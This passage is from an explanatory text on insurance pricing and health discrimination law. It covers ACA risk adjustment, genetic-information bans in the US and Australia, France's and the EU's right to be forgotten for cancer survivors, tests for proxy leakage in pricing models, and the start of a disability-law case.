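transfer = average premium × (insurer's relative risk − 1)

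Relative risk is the predicted cost of an insurer's members divided by the market average. It is 1.52 for insurer B, which receives $1,520 per member, and 0.48 for insurer A, which pays the same amount. The real ACA formula also accounts for the higher premiums that insurers already collect from older members.

The ACA formula predicts cost using a regression on age, sex, groups of diagnoses and some prescription drugs. A diabetic's medical history does not affect her premium, but it does affect how much her insurer receives for covering her. The law thus uses the predictive model to set payments between insurers instead of customers' premiums.

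In Ireland, everyone in a health insurance plan pays the same whatever their health. Boonen and colleagues describe this as strict demographic parity, but warn that the wider market may still be unfair if the scheme that shares costs between insurers is ineffective.

Australian health insurers share the cost of actual claims, which requires no model to predict costs from medical history. They pool part of their claims for older members, from 15% at ages 55–59 rising to 82% from age 85, along with part of any very large claim. However, an insurer that keeps a 75-year-old out of hospital has to share most of the savings with its competitors, and the age-based pool does not compensate an insurer for having many chronically ill 40-year-olds.

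### Groups that the formula underpays

A risk adjustment formula can be accurate on average and still pay too little for certain patients. The usual test is

net compensation = average payment for the group − average cost of the group

In a 2016 simulation, Ellen Montz and colleagues found that the ACA formula systematically underpaid insurers for people with mental illness or substance use disorders. Michael Geruso, Timothy Layton and Daniel Prinz reported in 2019 that ACA payments made most kinds of patients worth insuring but left a minority predictably unprofitable. Insurers could recognise these patients by the classes of drugs they needed, and tended to cover those drugs less generously.

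An insurer can't refuse people with health conditions or charge them a higher premium, but it can design a plan that they won't want. In 2015 Douglas Jacobs and Benjamin Sommers looked at how 48 Affordable Care Act plans covered a standard class of HIV drugs. Twelve of the plans made patients pay at least 30% of the cost of every drug in the class. Under community rating, people with HIV paid the same premium as everyone else, but they could pay thousands of dollars more a year at the pharmacy.

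Researchers have tried to fix the underpayment by changing the regression. An ordinary regression chooses predictions f<sub>i</sub> that are as close as possible to actual costs Y<sub>i</sub>. A fair regression adds a penalty for underpaying a chosen group g:

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> (Y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>)² + λ × (net compensation of g)²

A larger λ gives more weight to the group and less to overall accuracy. In 2020 Anna Zink and Sherri Rose tested several methods of this general kind on US insurance claims, with people who had mental illness or substance use disorders as the underpaid group. The methods could improve fairness to the group by as much as 98% while worsening overall fit by only about 4%.

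A formula can predict a group's average cost correctly and still make large errors for some of its members. Suppose that 20 of 100 members have a mental illness and cost $5,000 each, while the other 80 cost $2,000 each. The formula recognises the illness in only five of the 20, because the other 15 have diagnoses that are not on its list.

| | Ordinary regression | Regression with no underpayment of the group |
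|---|---|---|
| Payment for the five recognised | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Payment for everyone else | $2,474 | $2,000 |
| Net compensation of the group | −$1,895 | $0 |

The corrected formula pays the right amount for the group as a whole. But the insurer now makes $9,000 on each person with a recognised illness and loses $3,000 on each of the other 15. That loss is larger than before, so the insurer has a stronger reason to avoid them. The example is extreme because its formula uses only one fact, whereas a real one can spread the correction over many. Still, it shows why researchers should also check the payments within a corrected group.

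Montz and colleagues suggested adding the missing diagnoses, which would be more direct. But insurers then have a reason to record each diagnosis that brings in money more often.

Neither approach helps people who receive too little care. Their past costs are low, so a formula that matches those costs gives insurers no extra money to improve their care. A similar problem arose in the care-management study of Black and white patients. In 2019 Savannah Bergquist and colleagues proposed changing the data used to fit the formula so that they reflect desired spending instead of actual spending. Someone then has to decide the desired level, but using an ordinary formula is also a choice, because it treats past spending as correct.

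### Where medical pricing survives in the United States

The ACA rules leave out several kinds of health cover in which a person's medical history, or their colleagues', can still affect the price.

| Type of cover | How health can matter |
|---|---|
| Short-term plans | Insurers can refuse applicants, charge them more or exclude existing conditions |
| Medicare supplement policies | In most states, insurers can refuse or surcharge people who apply outside certain protected periods |
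| Large employers' plans | The group's past claims can affect its price |
| Level-funded plans for small employers | The price can reflect the expected claims of the employer's own workers |
| Farm Bureau plans, in some states | The organisation can refuse applicants or charge them more, because state law does not treat the plan as insurance |

Short-term plans were meant to fill brief gaps in coverage. A 2024 federal rule limits new ones to three months, or four with renewals. In August 2025, the government announced that it would not prioritize enforcing the limit and intended to revise the rule. Healthy people who no longer get a subsidy may find these plans attractive, and each healthy person who leaves an ACA plan makes the remaining pool slightly more expensive to insure.

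Medicare supplement policies, also called Medigap, pay some of the costs that the public Medicare programme leaves to older and disabled people. Federal law gives people six months to buy one without medical underwriting, starting when they are at least 65 and enrolled in Medicare's cover for doctors' services. After that, a person with heart disease who wants to change policies may be unable to. Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts and New York give people further chances to buy a policy regardless of their health. However, among people living near state borders, adverse selection is substantial in Connecticut, Maine and New York compared with neighbouring states where insurers only have to accept people when they first become eligible and then let them renew.

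Level-funded plans may have the largest effect on the ACA's own pool. In these plans, the employer pays a fixed monthly amount towards its workers' claims and buys separate insurance against unusually high ones. Nelson and colleagues report that enrolment in the regulated small-group market fell from 11.5 million in 2020 to 9.0 million in 2024, mainly because employers with 20 to 100 workers moved to level-funded or similar self-funded plans, which are exempt from community rating. Employers with healthy workers stand to gain the most from moving, and better predictions of medical cost help insurers find them. The firms that stay then face rising prices, like the sick customers in the 100-person example.

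## Family history of cancer under genetic discrimination laws

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) counts illness in a relative as genetic information and forbids health insurers to base prices on it. An insurer can charge a large employer more for its health plan because a worker has breast cancer, but not because a worker's mother had it. Under an Australian law that came into force on 8 October 2026, life insurers may no longer use genetic test results against applicants, but they can still charge a woman more because her mother had cancer.

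### Family history under GINA

A person's genetic information includes their own genetic tests, their relatives' tests, diseases in their relatives and any use of genetic counselling, according to the Department of Labor's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act*, a guide to the law for employers' plans. The Departments of the Treasury, Labor, and Health and Human Services' *Interim Final Rules Prohibiting Discrimination Based on Genetic Information in Health Insurance* (2009) cover relatives up to the fourth degree, such as a first cousin's children. The rules treat relatives by marriage or adoption like blood relatives, so a stepmother's cancer counts as genetic information about her stepchild even though they are not biologically related.

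Insurers may not request, require or buy family history before someone joins a plan, or for underwriting at any time. They also can't reward people for supplying it, so a plan that gives a discount for completing a health questionnaire must leave out questions about family history.

The later ban on health-based premiums in individual and small-group plans prohibits much of what GINA prohibits, but GINA still matters for large employers' plans and for Medigap. For example, a Medigap insurer can't reject a healthy man because his brother has heart disease, even if it rejected the brother for that reason.

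GINA does not stop an insurer from charging a group more because a member has a "manifested" disease, meaning one that a qualified health professional has diagnosed or could reasonably diagnose. A diagnosis based mainly on a genetic test doesn't count. A woman with a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, therefore has no manifested disease if she has no signs of cancer. If she develops cancer, the insurer can raise the price for the whole group, but it can't charge her more than her colleagues.

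Suppose a mother and her adult daughter belong to the same 100-member plan, and the mother's cancer adds $120,000 to the year's expected claims. The insurer can raise the premium by $100 a month per member, but it can't add anything for the daughter's higher risk of cancer, because the mother's diagnosis is genetic information about the daughter. The insurer can therefore use the diagnosis code to predict the mother's costs but not the daughter's. An insurer that predicts costs person by person, as Lumiata did, has to make sure its model doesn't use one relative's illness to predict another's costs.

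GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, according to slides from the actuarial society ASNY (2019). State laws on life insurance vary. Where a state has no rule, a life insurer can use family history and test results.

### The Australian ban

From 2019, Australian life insurers followed a voluntary moratorium. Under it, they could ask for genetic test results only when someone wanted a large amount of cover, such as more than A$500,000 on death (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) replaced the moratorium with a ban for policies of any size.

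The Act protects any genetic test result of the applicant or a blood relative. It also protects the fact that one of them has had, plans to have or has been advised to have a test. It does not protect the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in either of them, even if a genetic test contributed to the diagnosis. The Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) gives the example of Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that can lead to colon cancer. An insurer can't use a test result that shows Lynch syndrome, but it can use a diagnosis of colon cancer.

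| Fact about an applicant | US health insurer, large employer's plan | US life insurer, under federal law | Australian life insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own diagnosed cancer | Can raise the group's price | Can use | Can use |
| Her mother's cancer | Cannot use | Can use | Can use |
| A BRCA1 result, hers or her mother's | Cannot use | Can use | Can use only if volunteered, and only if it does her no harm |

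An Australian insurer breaks the law if it bases a life cover decision on underwriting in which anyone sought or used protected information. This is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove intent. The maximum fine is 60 penalty units and the maximum civil penalty is 5,000, both measured in units that rise with inflation. The insurer is liable even if the information didn't affect the decision or another company did the underwriting. An insurer that buys a risk score from another company therefore needs to know what information went into it.

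The ban also affects how insurers collect data. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the government's explanatory memorandum says the definition of soliciting should stop insurers from requesting full medical records that may include genetic tests. An insurer that wants electronic health records for an underwriting model will have to get them without the protected parts.

The Act also amends disability law so that a life insurer can't defend discrimination based on protected genetic information as reasonable. The government must review the ban every five years, looking at whether it gives people reasonable certainty and has had unintended consequences. The Australian Human Rights Commission, in its *Comments* (2025) on the draft, wanted the reviews to also consider whether the ban eliminates discrimination, but the Act does not require this.

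The ban applies to an older policy only if the insurer and customer change its terms. Someone who already pays a surcharge because of a test result can keep paying it or apply for a new policy, which may cost more because she is now older or less healthy.

The law's main purpose was to encourage people to take genetic tests. A co-leader of a screening study at Monash University writes in BioNews that it "protects the decision to undergo genetic testing". Given that purpose, it makes sense to treat family history differently. A woman can avoid a bad test result by not taking the test, but she can't avoid her mother's cancer, so a surcharge for it gives her no reason to stay away from a clinic. The distinction is harder to defend on grounds of fairness, because no one chooses to inherit a variant or to have a mother with cancer. GINA treats the two more consistently, at least within health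 insurance.

### Who pays a surcharge on family history

Family history carries some of the information that the Australian law bans. Suppose that 1 person in 300 has a variant that raises the risk of cancer, and that 60% of carriers and 10% of other people have a family history of the disease. Among 300,000 applicants, 600 of the 1,000 carriers and 29,900 of the 299,000 other people would have a family history. An applicant with a family history would therefore have about a 2% chance of carrying the variant, compared with about 0.15% for an applicant without one.

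| | Family history | No family history |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 600 | 400 |
| Non-carriers | 29,900 | 269,100 |
| Share who are carriers | 2.0% | 0.15% |

The 2% figure comes from Bayes' rule:

P(carrier | family history) = (0.6 × 1/300) / (0.6 × 1/300 + 0.1 × 299/300) ≈ 0.02

People with a family history are about 13 times as likely to carry the variant as people without one, but 98% of them don't carry it.

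Suppose the expected claim is A$400 a year for a non-carrier and A$1,400 for a carrier, and that family history raises the expected claim only because it makes carrying the variant more likely. An insurer that could see every test result would charge carriers A$1,000 more. An insurer that could see only family history would charge about A$420 to people with a family history of cancer and A$401 to everyone else. Non-carriers would pay 98% of the total surcharge.

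The ban works well for carriers in this example, who pay on average only A$9 more than non-carriers instead of A$1,000 more. The earlier rule for deleting a field from a pricing model gives the same A$9 gap, because family history predicts carrier status with an R² of only 0.009.

Actual surcharges for family history may be larger. The underwriter in the first life insurance example added 10% for a mother's cancer. On an A$400 premium, that would be A$40, about twice what this variant can justify. Other genes or shared family habits and surroundings might account for the rest. If they don't, people with a family history are paying too much even by the standard of actuarial fairness.

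A model with a more detailed family history could approximate the banned test result much more closely. Suppose that 30% of carriers, but only 0.2% of other people, have two close relatives who had cancer before the age of 50. That describes 300 carriers and 598 non-carriers, so about one in three people with this history has the variant. An insurer using an accurate model would charge them about A$332 more than everyone else. The average gap between carriers and non-carriers would be only A$99, but those 300 carriers would pay about a third of the surcharge that the law was meant to spare them, and the 598 non-carriers would pay the same extra amount.

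An insurer might also infer a test result from someone's medical care. The Australian Human Rights Commission asked Parliament to protect information inferred from regular screening, prescriptions or preventive care. *Key issues*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report on the bill, records similar requests, including one to ban risk scores and other proxies based on genetic data. The final Act does not expressly mention any of these.

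Preventive surgery is an especially hard case. Monash University's *Genetic discrimination ban paves the way for expansion of life-saving DNA screening* describes a 22-year-old student with a BRCA2 variant who had both breasts removed to prevent cancer. An insurer could learn almost as much from a record of that operation in someone who has never had cancer as from the genetic test. The Act lets insurers use information about treatment for a diagnosed disease. Preventive surgery isn't such treatment, but a record of it isn't clearly information about a genetic test either, so a court may have to decide whether insurers can use it.

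The Council of Australian Life Insurers (2026) warns that the law could stop insurers from using ordinary cholesterol and blood sugar tests, because its definition of genetic testing includes the analysis of biomarkers to "predict the individual's risk of developing a disease in the future". The US guide to GINA, by contrast, states that a cholesterol test is not a genetic test. The insurers' reading is plausible, and if it is correct, the law could restrict a model like MassMutual's, which uses such tests to predict deaths. The Australian government can exclude particular tests by regulation, but its 2026 draft did not exclude these.

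### Volunteering a negative test

An Australian with a family history of cancer may be able to avoid the surcharge by volunteering a negative genetic test result. She, her agent or a doctor she has authorised must knowingly give the insurer the result, and the insurer must not have asked for it. She or her agent must also consent in writing to its use, and using it must not disadvantage her.

Favourable genetic test results helped some applicants before the ban. According to industry figures in the Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024), insurers made more than 200,000 underwriting decisions in 2022, and applicants disclosed a genetic test in 1,674 of them. The test improved the outcome in 231 cases, worsened it in 90 and made no difference in the rest.

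This option helps only people who have had a test and know that they can volunteer the result. Monash University notes that strict criteria limit access to publicly funded testing. Insurers are unsure whether they may tell customers about the option, because the Act forbids them to encourage anyone to provide a result. The explanatory memorandum suggests that they may, but the Council of Australian Life Insurers wants the Act itself to include this permission. Even a negative result may not remove the whole surcharge. A negative result is most informative when a relative has a known variant, because otherwise the cancers in the family may have a cause that the test didn't cover.

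Each person who volunteers a negative test result also makes the remaining people with a family history look riskier. In the example, 600 of the 30,500 people with a family history are carriers.

| Share of non-carriers with a family history who volunteer a negative test | Carriers among those who don't | Extra expected cost of those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | A$20 |
| Half | 3.9% | A$39 |
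| 90% | 16.7% | A$167 |
| All | 100% | A$1,000 |

An insurer could charge these amounts without asking anyone about a test, by setting prices from the past claims of people who had a family history and volunteered no test result. The Act does not clearly forbid this. The effect is probably small now because few people volunteer results, but it could grow if testing becomes routine. The exception for favourable results would then gradually undo the protection for carriers.

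### Fear of insurers as a reason to avoid testing

The case for the Australian ban relied heavily on evidence that people were avoiding useful tests. Monash University's DNA Screen study offered testing to 10,000 adults aged 18 to 40. Another 7,642 people registered their interest but did not take part. Of the 591 who answered a survey about their reasons, 338 (57%) mentioned insurance, according to the Australian Treasury. However, more than nine in ten of the people who dropped out did not answer the survey.

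Researchers at Monash also surveyed health practitioners, 39% of whom reported patients delaying a test because of concerns about life insurance, and 18% of whom reported patients declining one. Both figures are shares of practitioners, not patients, and a practitioner may have been thinking of one patient among hundreds.

Actuaries and insurers replied with studies in which only 4% to 6% of people gave insurance as their main reason for declining a test. This is consistent with the 57% figure, because many people may worry about insurance but decide mainly for other reasons.

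A study of families with colorectal cancer in the state of Victoria offers more convincing evidence, because it recorded what people did. The share who declined testing more than doubled when researchers told participants how the results might affect their insurance, according to a submission quoted by the Senate committee. Surveys by the charity Ovarian Cancer Australia suggest that restricting insurers can make insurance less of a deterrent to testing. Among people who declined a test, 26% cited uncertainty about life insurance in 2018 and 13% in 2022, after the moratorium began. But two surveys can't show that the moratorium caused the change.

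The Treasury assumed that fear of insurers prevented or delayed between 1% and 10% of genetic tests, or roughly 3,800 to 41,800 a year. If 1% of those tests would have revealed a higher risk of disease, between 38 and 418 people a year were not learning of their risk in time or at all. The Treasury expected a total ban to reduce this number to zero, although it found no research on whether bans in other countries had increased testing. In *Code on genetic testing and insurance*, its 2025 review of Britain's rules, the UK government also planned to gather more evidence on whether worries about insurance affect people's willingness to be tested. There is good reason to believe that some people avoid tests because of insurers, but nobody knows how many of them will get tested after a ban.

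### Applicants who know their results

Life insurers worry that a woman who learns she has a BRCA1 variant might keep the result to herself and buy far more cover than she otherwise would, which is a form of adverse selection.

*The Impact of Genetic Testing on Life Insurance Mortality* (Lombardo, 2018), written at the reinsurer Munich Re for the Society of Actuaries, estimates what it would cost US insurers to lose access to genetic test results and family history. In its model of 13 medical conditions, claims on new policies would rise by 4% to 8% if insurers could see family history but not test results, and by 5% to 10% if they could see neither. Extending a ban to family history would therefore add only one or two percentage points in this model, though Lombardo expects the true cost to be higher because insurers also use family history for conditions outside the 13.

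The estimates depend mainly on the assumptions that one person in 30 takes a genetic test each year and that people with a bad result buy an average of $700,000 of cover. Halving both figures reduces the estimated increase in claims by 75%, from 4–8% to 1–2%. Australia's public health scheme funded 376,140 genetic tests in 2022–23, or about one for every 68 people, which is closer to the halved rate of one in 60. That count includes tests to diagnose people who were already ill but excludes tests bought privately.

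The Australian Treasury arrived at a much lower estimate of about A$900,000 a year for the whole industry. The Treasury considered only Huntington's disease, an untreatable inherited disorder that everyone with the variant develops if they live long enough. It estimated that 21 of 250,000 applicants a year would have the disease and that 3% of them, or 0.63 people, would have no diagnosis or family history to disclose. It assumed that these applicants would buy twice the median amount of death cover.

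This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that insurers can charge the right price to anyone with a family history. In the earlier example, carriers with a family history cost insurers A$1,400 a year but pay only about A$420, so they too would gain from buying extra cover.

The size of the loss depends on how many carriers know their status and how they respond. Monash University estimates that around nine in ten Australians at high genetic risk have not been identified. If 100 of the 1,000 carriers in the example know their results and double their cover, the insurer loses about A$99,000 a year, less than 0.1% of its claims. If all 1,000 know and buy five times as much cover, it loses about A$4 million a year, or 3% of its claims. People who learn of a risk may reduce it through screening or a healthier lifestyle. The Actuaries Institute's *The use of genetic testing results in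 life insurance* (2026) lists this among the factors that could lower costs in the long term.

These figures are all projections. The Treasury looked for evidence of actual losses in countries with similar restrictions and found none, and submissions from the industry and others didn't provide any. Canada has had one of the strictest bans since 2017. Nobody may demand a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract, and offenders face fines of up to C$1 million or five years in prison. Before the ban, Hoy and Durnin (2012), in *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information*, advised Canada's Privacy Commissioner that such a law would probably not harm insurers significantly. The UK uses an agreement between the government and insurers instead of a statute. The agreement lets insurers consider a predictive test only for Huntington's disease, and only for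 some large policies.

The lack of reported losses counts against the more alarming forecasts, but it doesn't rule out a slow increase in claims. Lombardo expected claims to rise by less than 1% at first and by up to about 5% after 30 years. Bans also make the effect harder to measure, because an insurer that can't ask who has taken a test can't compare claims from people who have with claims from people who haven't. Australia's first review, due after October 2031, will face the same problem.

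## Cancer survivors and the right to have an old diagnosis ignored

In France, people who finished cancer treatment more than five years ago and have not relapsed don't have to mention the cancer when they insure a loan. Campaigners call this the right to be forgotten. It matters most to people buying a home, because French banks usually want borrowers to insure their repayments against death and disability. If an insurer turns down a cancer survivor, she may be unable to buy the home.

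### The five-year rule in France

France first dealt with the problem through AERAS, an agreement between the state, banks, insurers and patients' groups. It took effect in 2007 and aims to widen access to loan insurance, according to the Institut national du cancer's *Accès à l'emprunt et droit à l'oubli après un cancer* (2023). Before 2022, survivors had to wait ten years after treatment for the right to have their diagnosis ignored, or five if they were diagnosed before age 21, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Droit à l'oubli*.

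The Lemoine law of 2022 cut the wait to five years for all cancers and added hepatitis C. It also ended health questions for many home loans. The final text, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi pour un accès plus juste, plus simple* (2022), bars an insurer from requesting any health information or examination if it covers no more than €200,000 of the person's outstanding loans and the new loan ends before the person turns 60. A couple who each insure half can borrow €400,000 without health questions.

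| Borrower's situation | What the insurer may do |
|---|---|
| Any illness, insured share up to €200,000, loan repaid before age 60 | Ask nothing about health |
| Cancer or hepatitis C, treatment ended over five years ago | Ask about health, but not about that illness |
| Illness on the AERAS reference grid | Ask about it, but the grid bans or limits surcharges and exclusions |
| Other illness | Ask about it, and charge more, exclude it or refuse cover |

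The grid can help people with larger loans, up to €420,000 if they repay before they turn 70, and it shortens the wait for some cancers. *Article L1141-5 of the French Public Health Code*, in French Business Law's translation, requires the agreement to extend these protections to other illnesses, especially chronic ones, once treatment can limit their effects significantly and durably. The Lemoine law ordered talks on this but left the outcome to the negotiators. A waiting period that starts when treatment ends doesn't help someone with diabetes, whose treatment never ends, so people with chronic conditions depend on the grid or on keeping their loans small.

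### The EU directive

A weaker version of the right has applied across the European Union since 20 November 2026. Directive 2023/2225 requires each member state to set a period after which insurers may not use data about a cancer diagnosis for insurance linked to a credit agreement. The period can last at most 15 years after treatment ends, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Consumer credits*. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) excludes loans secured by a mortgage, so a survivor can rely on it when insuring a car loan but needs a stronger national law when insuring a mortgage.

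Member states had until November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and their choices differ. In Malta, the financial regulator's *Circular in Relation to Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament* (MFSA, 2025) set a wait of ten years, or five for people under 21 at their last treatment. Spain had already adopted the right, with a five-year wait, in June 2023, but almost a year later the website Ending Discrimination Against Cancer Survivors reported that a lack of resources had kept the authorities from putting it into practice.

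Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, opposed an EU-wide right. In *The Consumer Credit Directive*, it argued that such a right was incompatible with private insurance and would harm consumers, including the survivors it was meant to help. The federation preferred a code of conduct, but talks on one ended in 2024 without agreement. The insurers' concern about adverse selection is weaker for insurance tied to a loan than for ordinary life insurance, because the loan limits how much cover a person can buy and a bank must approve the loan first.

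### Survival and the length of the wait

French law requires the waiting periods to keep up with advances in treatment and scientific data, but it doesn't specify how low a survivor's risk must be. When the Ministère de la Santé announced the uniform five-year period, it pointed out that the average applicant for a home loan is 36. That figure shows who benefits, but not their chances of survival.

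The usual figure for five-year survival, counted from diagnosis, doesn't answer the question either, because it includes people who died before they could apply. An insurer needs the excess death rate among people who have already lived for t years after treatment:

excess(t) = death rate of survivors after t years − death rate of similar people who never had cancer

Here are invented figures for two cancers, in extra deaths per 1,000 people a year.

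| Years since treatment | Cancer A | Cancer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

If one extra death per 1,000 is small enough to ignore, the wait should be three years for cancer A and 15 for cancer B. Under a single five-year rule, people who had cancer A wait two years too long, and people who had cancer B pay the standard price while their expected claims on a €150,000 loan are still €1,200 a year higher.

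Real cancers also differ in how late they can return. Testicular cancer seldom returns after five years, but some breast cancers do. In 2017 Hongchao Pan and colleagues reported on about 63,000 women with hormone-sensitive breast cancer who were free of disease after five years of hormone treatment. Recurrences continued at a steady rate for the next 15 years. The risk of recurrence elsewhere in the body during that time ranged from 10% to 41%, depending on the original tumour.

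The French grid can shorten a wait that is too long, but no cancer can have a wait of more than five years, so the law leaves some waits too short by actuarial standards. The cost to other borrowers is probably modest. If one customer in 1,000 had cancer B five years ago, the extra €1,200 comes to €1.20 per customer.

### Prices and cover without the questionnaire

The French financial sector's advisory committee, the CCSF, reviewed the Lemoine law in its *Bilan de l'assurance emprunteur* (2023). It found that about 58% of borrowers between January 2022 and May 2023 insured less than €200,000, but only 23% of the banks' standard policies came without medical selection. The age limit was the main reason for the gap, though the figures also include five months before the rule took effect. By the end of 2024, 39% of new policies from banks' insurers and 22% of those from their competitors came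 without medical selection, according to the CCSF's *Avis du Comité consultatif du secteur financier sur les contrats d'assurance emprunteur* (2026).

The effect on prices depended on the type of insurer. Banks' insurers, whose standard policies cover more than 72% of loans, told the committee that they had not changed their price lists. In practice, they gave smaller reductions to customers who answered no health questions. Most competing insurers introduced a price gap of 15% to 25% between policies with and without a health questionnaire. On average, they raised the price of policies without a questionnaire by about 10% and cut the price of policies with one by about 8%.

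This gap could lead to adverse selection because it gives healthy people a reason to leave the shared pool. Patients' groups told the CCSF that some sellers question customers informally and advise the healthy ones to borrow more or insure a larger share, so that they exceed the limit and can buy a cheaper policy with a questionnaire.

Insurers feared a different kind of adverse selection, in which people who knew they were dying would borrow to buy a house, expecting the insurance to pay off the loan and leave the house to their heirs. The CCSF found only a few early claims like this. However, home lending had fallen by about 40% since 2021 and banks had become stricter, so the CCSF couldn't rule out more of them when loans are easier to get.

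Some insurers that stopped asking about illness also stopped covering illnesses that customers had before the contract. The 2026 opinion counted 24 policies that exclude these illnesses even for customers who were asked no health questions. A borrower with rheumatoid arthritis could pay for such a policy for years and then receive nothing when the arthritis stopped her working. Some of these exclusions don't apply to illnesses covered by the right to be forgotten, which protects people whose cancer treatment ended long ago but not people who finished it last year.

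Insurers' defenders reply that an exclusion only defines the risk covered and requires no personal information. That describes the clause fairly, but the borrower still bears the cost of an illness that the insurer may not ask about. Most committee members took this view, and the CCSF concluded that the exclusions conflict with the law's aim. In the same opinion, the insurers made several other commitments but did not promise to drop these clauses.

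Banks' insurers refused between 2.5% and 3.8% of death claims in 2020–2023, and their competitors refused between 2.5% and 8.3%. These figures combine policies with and without a questionnaire, so they can't show whether claims were refused more often for people with past illnesses.

In *Assurance emprunteur* (2026), the deputy Océane Godard asked the government to raise the limits to €275,000 and age 65. The government replied that claims on long loans take years to appear and that the CCSF and the insurance supervisor must study the effects first. The CCSF plans to review prices and claims by 2028.

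### How other records reveal a deleted diagnosis

An insurer that deletes the cancer field from its pricing model to comply may still have other data that reveals the diagnosis. Someone treated for bowel cancer may have records of an operation, yearly scans and nine months off work. Prescriptions can be even more revealing, because some drugs have few uses other than treating cancer. A bank that sells its own insurance might notice from a customer's account that her salary once stopped for most of a year.

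Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applicants are cancer survivors past the waiting period. Of these, 120 have had an operation followed by yearly scans, and 98 of the other 9,800 applicants have too. A model can't identify survivors with certainty from this pattern, but 55% of applicants with it are survivors, compared with 2% of all applicants.

### A leakage test

A leakage test measures how much the remaining fields reveal and whether survivors pay more as a result.

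1. Obtain records that include the diagnosis. French insurers may not ask applicants for it after five years, so a regulator or researcher may have to link the insurer's data to a cancer registry.
2. Label the survivors who are past the waiting period, and compare them with people who never had cancer. Leave out recent patients, whose illness the insurer may still consider.
3. Train a separate model to predict this label from the fields that the pricing model uses, and test it on people who were not in the training data.
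4. Measure how well it separates the two groups.
5. Compare the premiums of survivors with those of otherwise similar people.
6. Remove the most revealing fields, retrain the pricing model and repeat the test.

Accuracy is a poor measure for the fourth step. In the example, a model that classed nobody as a survivor would be right 98% of the time. A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random survivor gets a higher score than a random person who never had cancer, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that uses only the operation-and-scans pattern has

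AUC = (1 + 120/200 − 98/9,800) / 2 = 0.795

A high AUC shows only that the model could charge survivors more. Suppose the insurer trains the model to predict past premiums, which included a €300 surcharge for cancer and nothing for operations or scans. Once the insurer deletes the diagnosis and retrains, the model adds about €165 for people with the pattern and €2 for everyone else. Survivors then pay €100 extra on average and other people €4. The €96 gap is about a third of the original surcharge, and the 120 survivors with the pattern pay most of it.

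The fifth step depends on who counts as similar. If the tester matches survivors with people who had the same operations and scans, the gap will be zero, because the model produces the same price for anyone with the same data. The tester should match people on age, smoking, loan size and illnesses that the insurer may consider, but not on traces of the cancer. Some facts are hard to classify. For example, chemotherapy can damage the heart, and matching on heart disease would hide any surcharge for that damage.

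Small groups also make the comparison unreliable. If premiums among similar people have a standard deviation of €150, the average for 200 survivors has a standard error of about €11, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of €96. With only ten survivors, the standard error would be about €47, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence.

### Inferred diagnoses and old training data

It isn't clear whether these laws cover a diagnosis that a model infers. French law bars insurers from collecting medical information about the cancer after the time limit. A gap in someone's work history is not medical information, so an insurer that uses it to infer a past cancer may not have broken that rule. But the law also forbids higher prices or exclusions that result from the past cancer, and a surcharge based on such an inference seems to fall under this second ban.

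The directive restricts the use of personal data "concerning" a diagnosis, which would include data the insurer already holds. A score that estimates whether someone has had cancer plausibly concerns a diagnosis. The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in a 2022 data protection case, treating information that indirectly reveals sensitive facts as sensitive. A pricing model that charges more to people who have had scans, without calculating such a score, is a harder case, and the directive's cancer provision doesn't mention inferences.

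The provision also doesn't specify whether insurers must retrain models built on old records. In the example, retraining causes the leak. The old model had a cancer field, so it attributed the whole €300 to cancer and none to scans. If the insurer kept that model and entered "no cancer" for every survivor past the waiting period, none of them would pay a surcharge. If the €300 reflected a real cost, the insurer could recover it by adding €6 to everyone's premium. The formula for removing proxy effects would do the same here.

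This solution relies on diagnoses in old records, and a strict reading of the directive might forbid insurers to use them after each person's waiting period. Old records also reflect old treatments, so they may overstate the risk from a cancer that doctors now treat better. As insurers stop collecting old diagnoses, they will eventually have to train new models without them. Models trained on recent premiums should gradually lose the surcharge, because survivors no longer pay it. Models trained on deaths will still produce higher prices for people with operations and scans on their records if survivors still die earlier than other people.

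## Disability law and the statistics an insurer must show

The right to be forgotten protects people whose cancer treatment ended years ago, but disability law can also protect people who are still ill. Australia's Disability Discrimination Act 1992 covers physical and mental conditions that a person has, once had or may develop in the future. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers impairments with a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities, and it covers cancer, HIV infection and multiple sclerosis from diagnosis. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) covers impairments that substantially limit a major life activity, including the functioning of an organ. British and American courts generally disregard the benefit of treatment when deciding whether someone is disabled, so a person with diabetes can still qualify while taking insulin.

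A surcharge for one of these conditions is discrimination unless an exception applies. All three countries have an exception for insurers, but the evidence insurers must show differs greatly between them.

### Ingram v QBE

Will Ingram, an Australian school student, had QBE travel insurance for a 2012 school trip to New York. He had no history of mental illness when the policy began in December 2011, but early the next year he developed depression and cancelled the trip on medical advice. QBE refused to pay because the policy excluded any claim caused directly or indirectly by mental illness. Ingram took QBE to the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal and won in December 2015, as his lawyers recount in Victoria Legal Aid's *Case note* (2016).

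QBE argued that Ingram had no disability when it sold the policy. The tribunal held that the law also protects people against discrimination over a disability they may have in the future. Both the exclusion and the refusal to pay were therefore discrimination, and QBE had to prove a defence.

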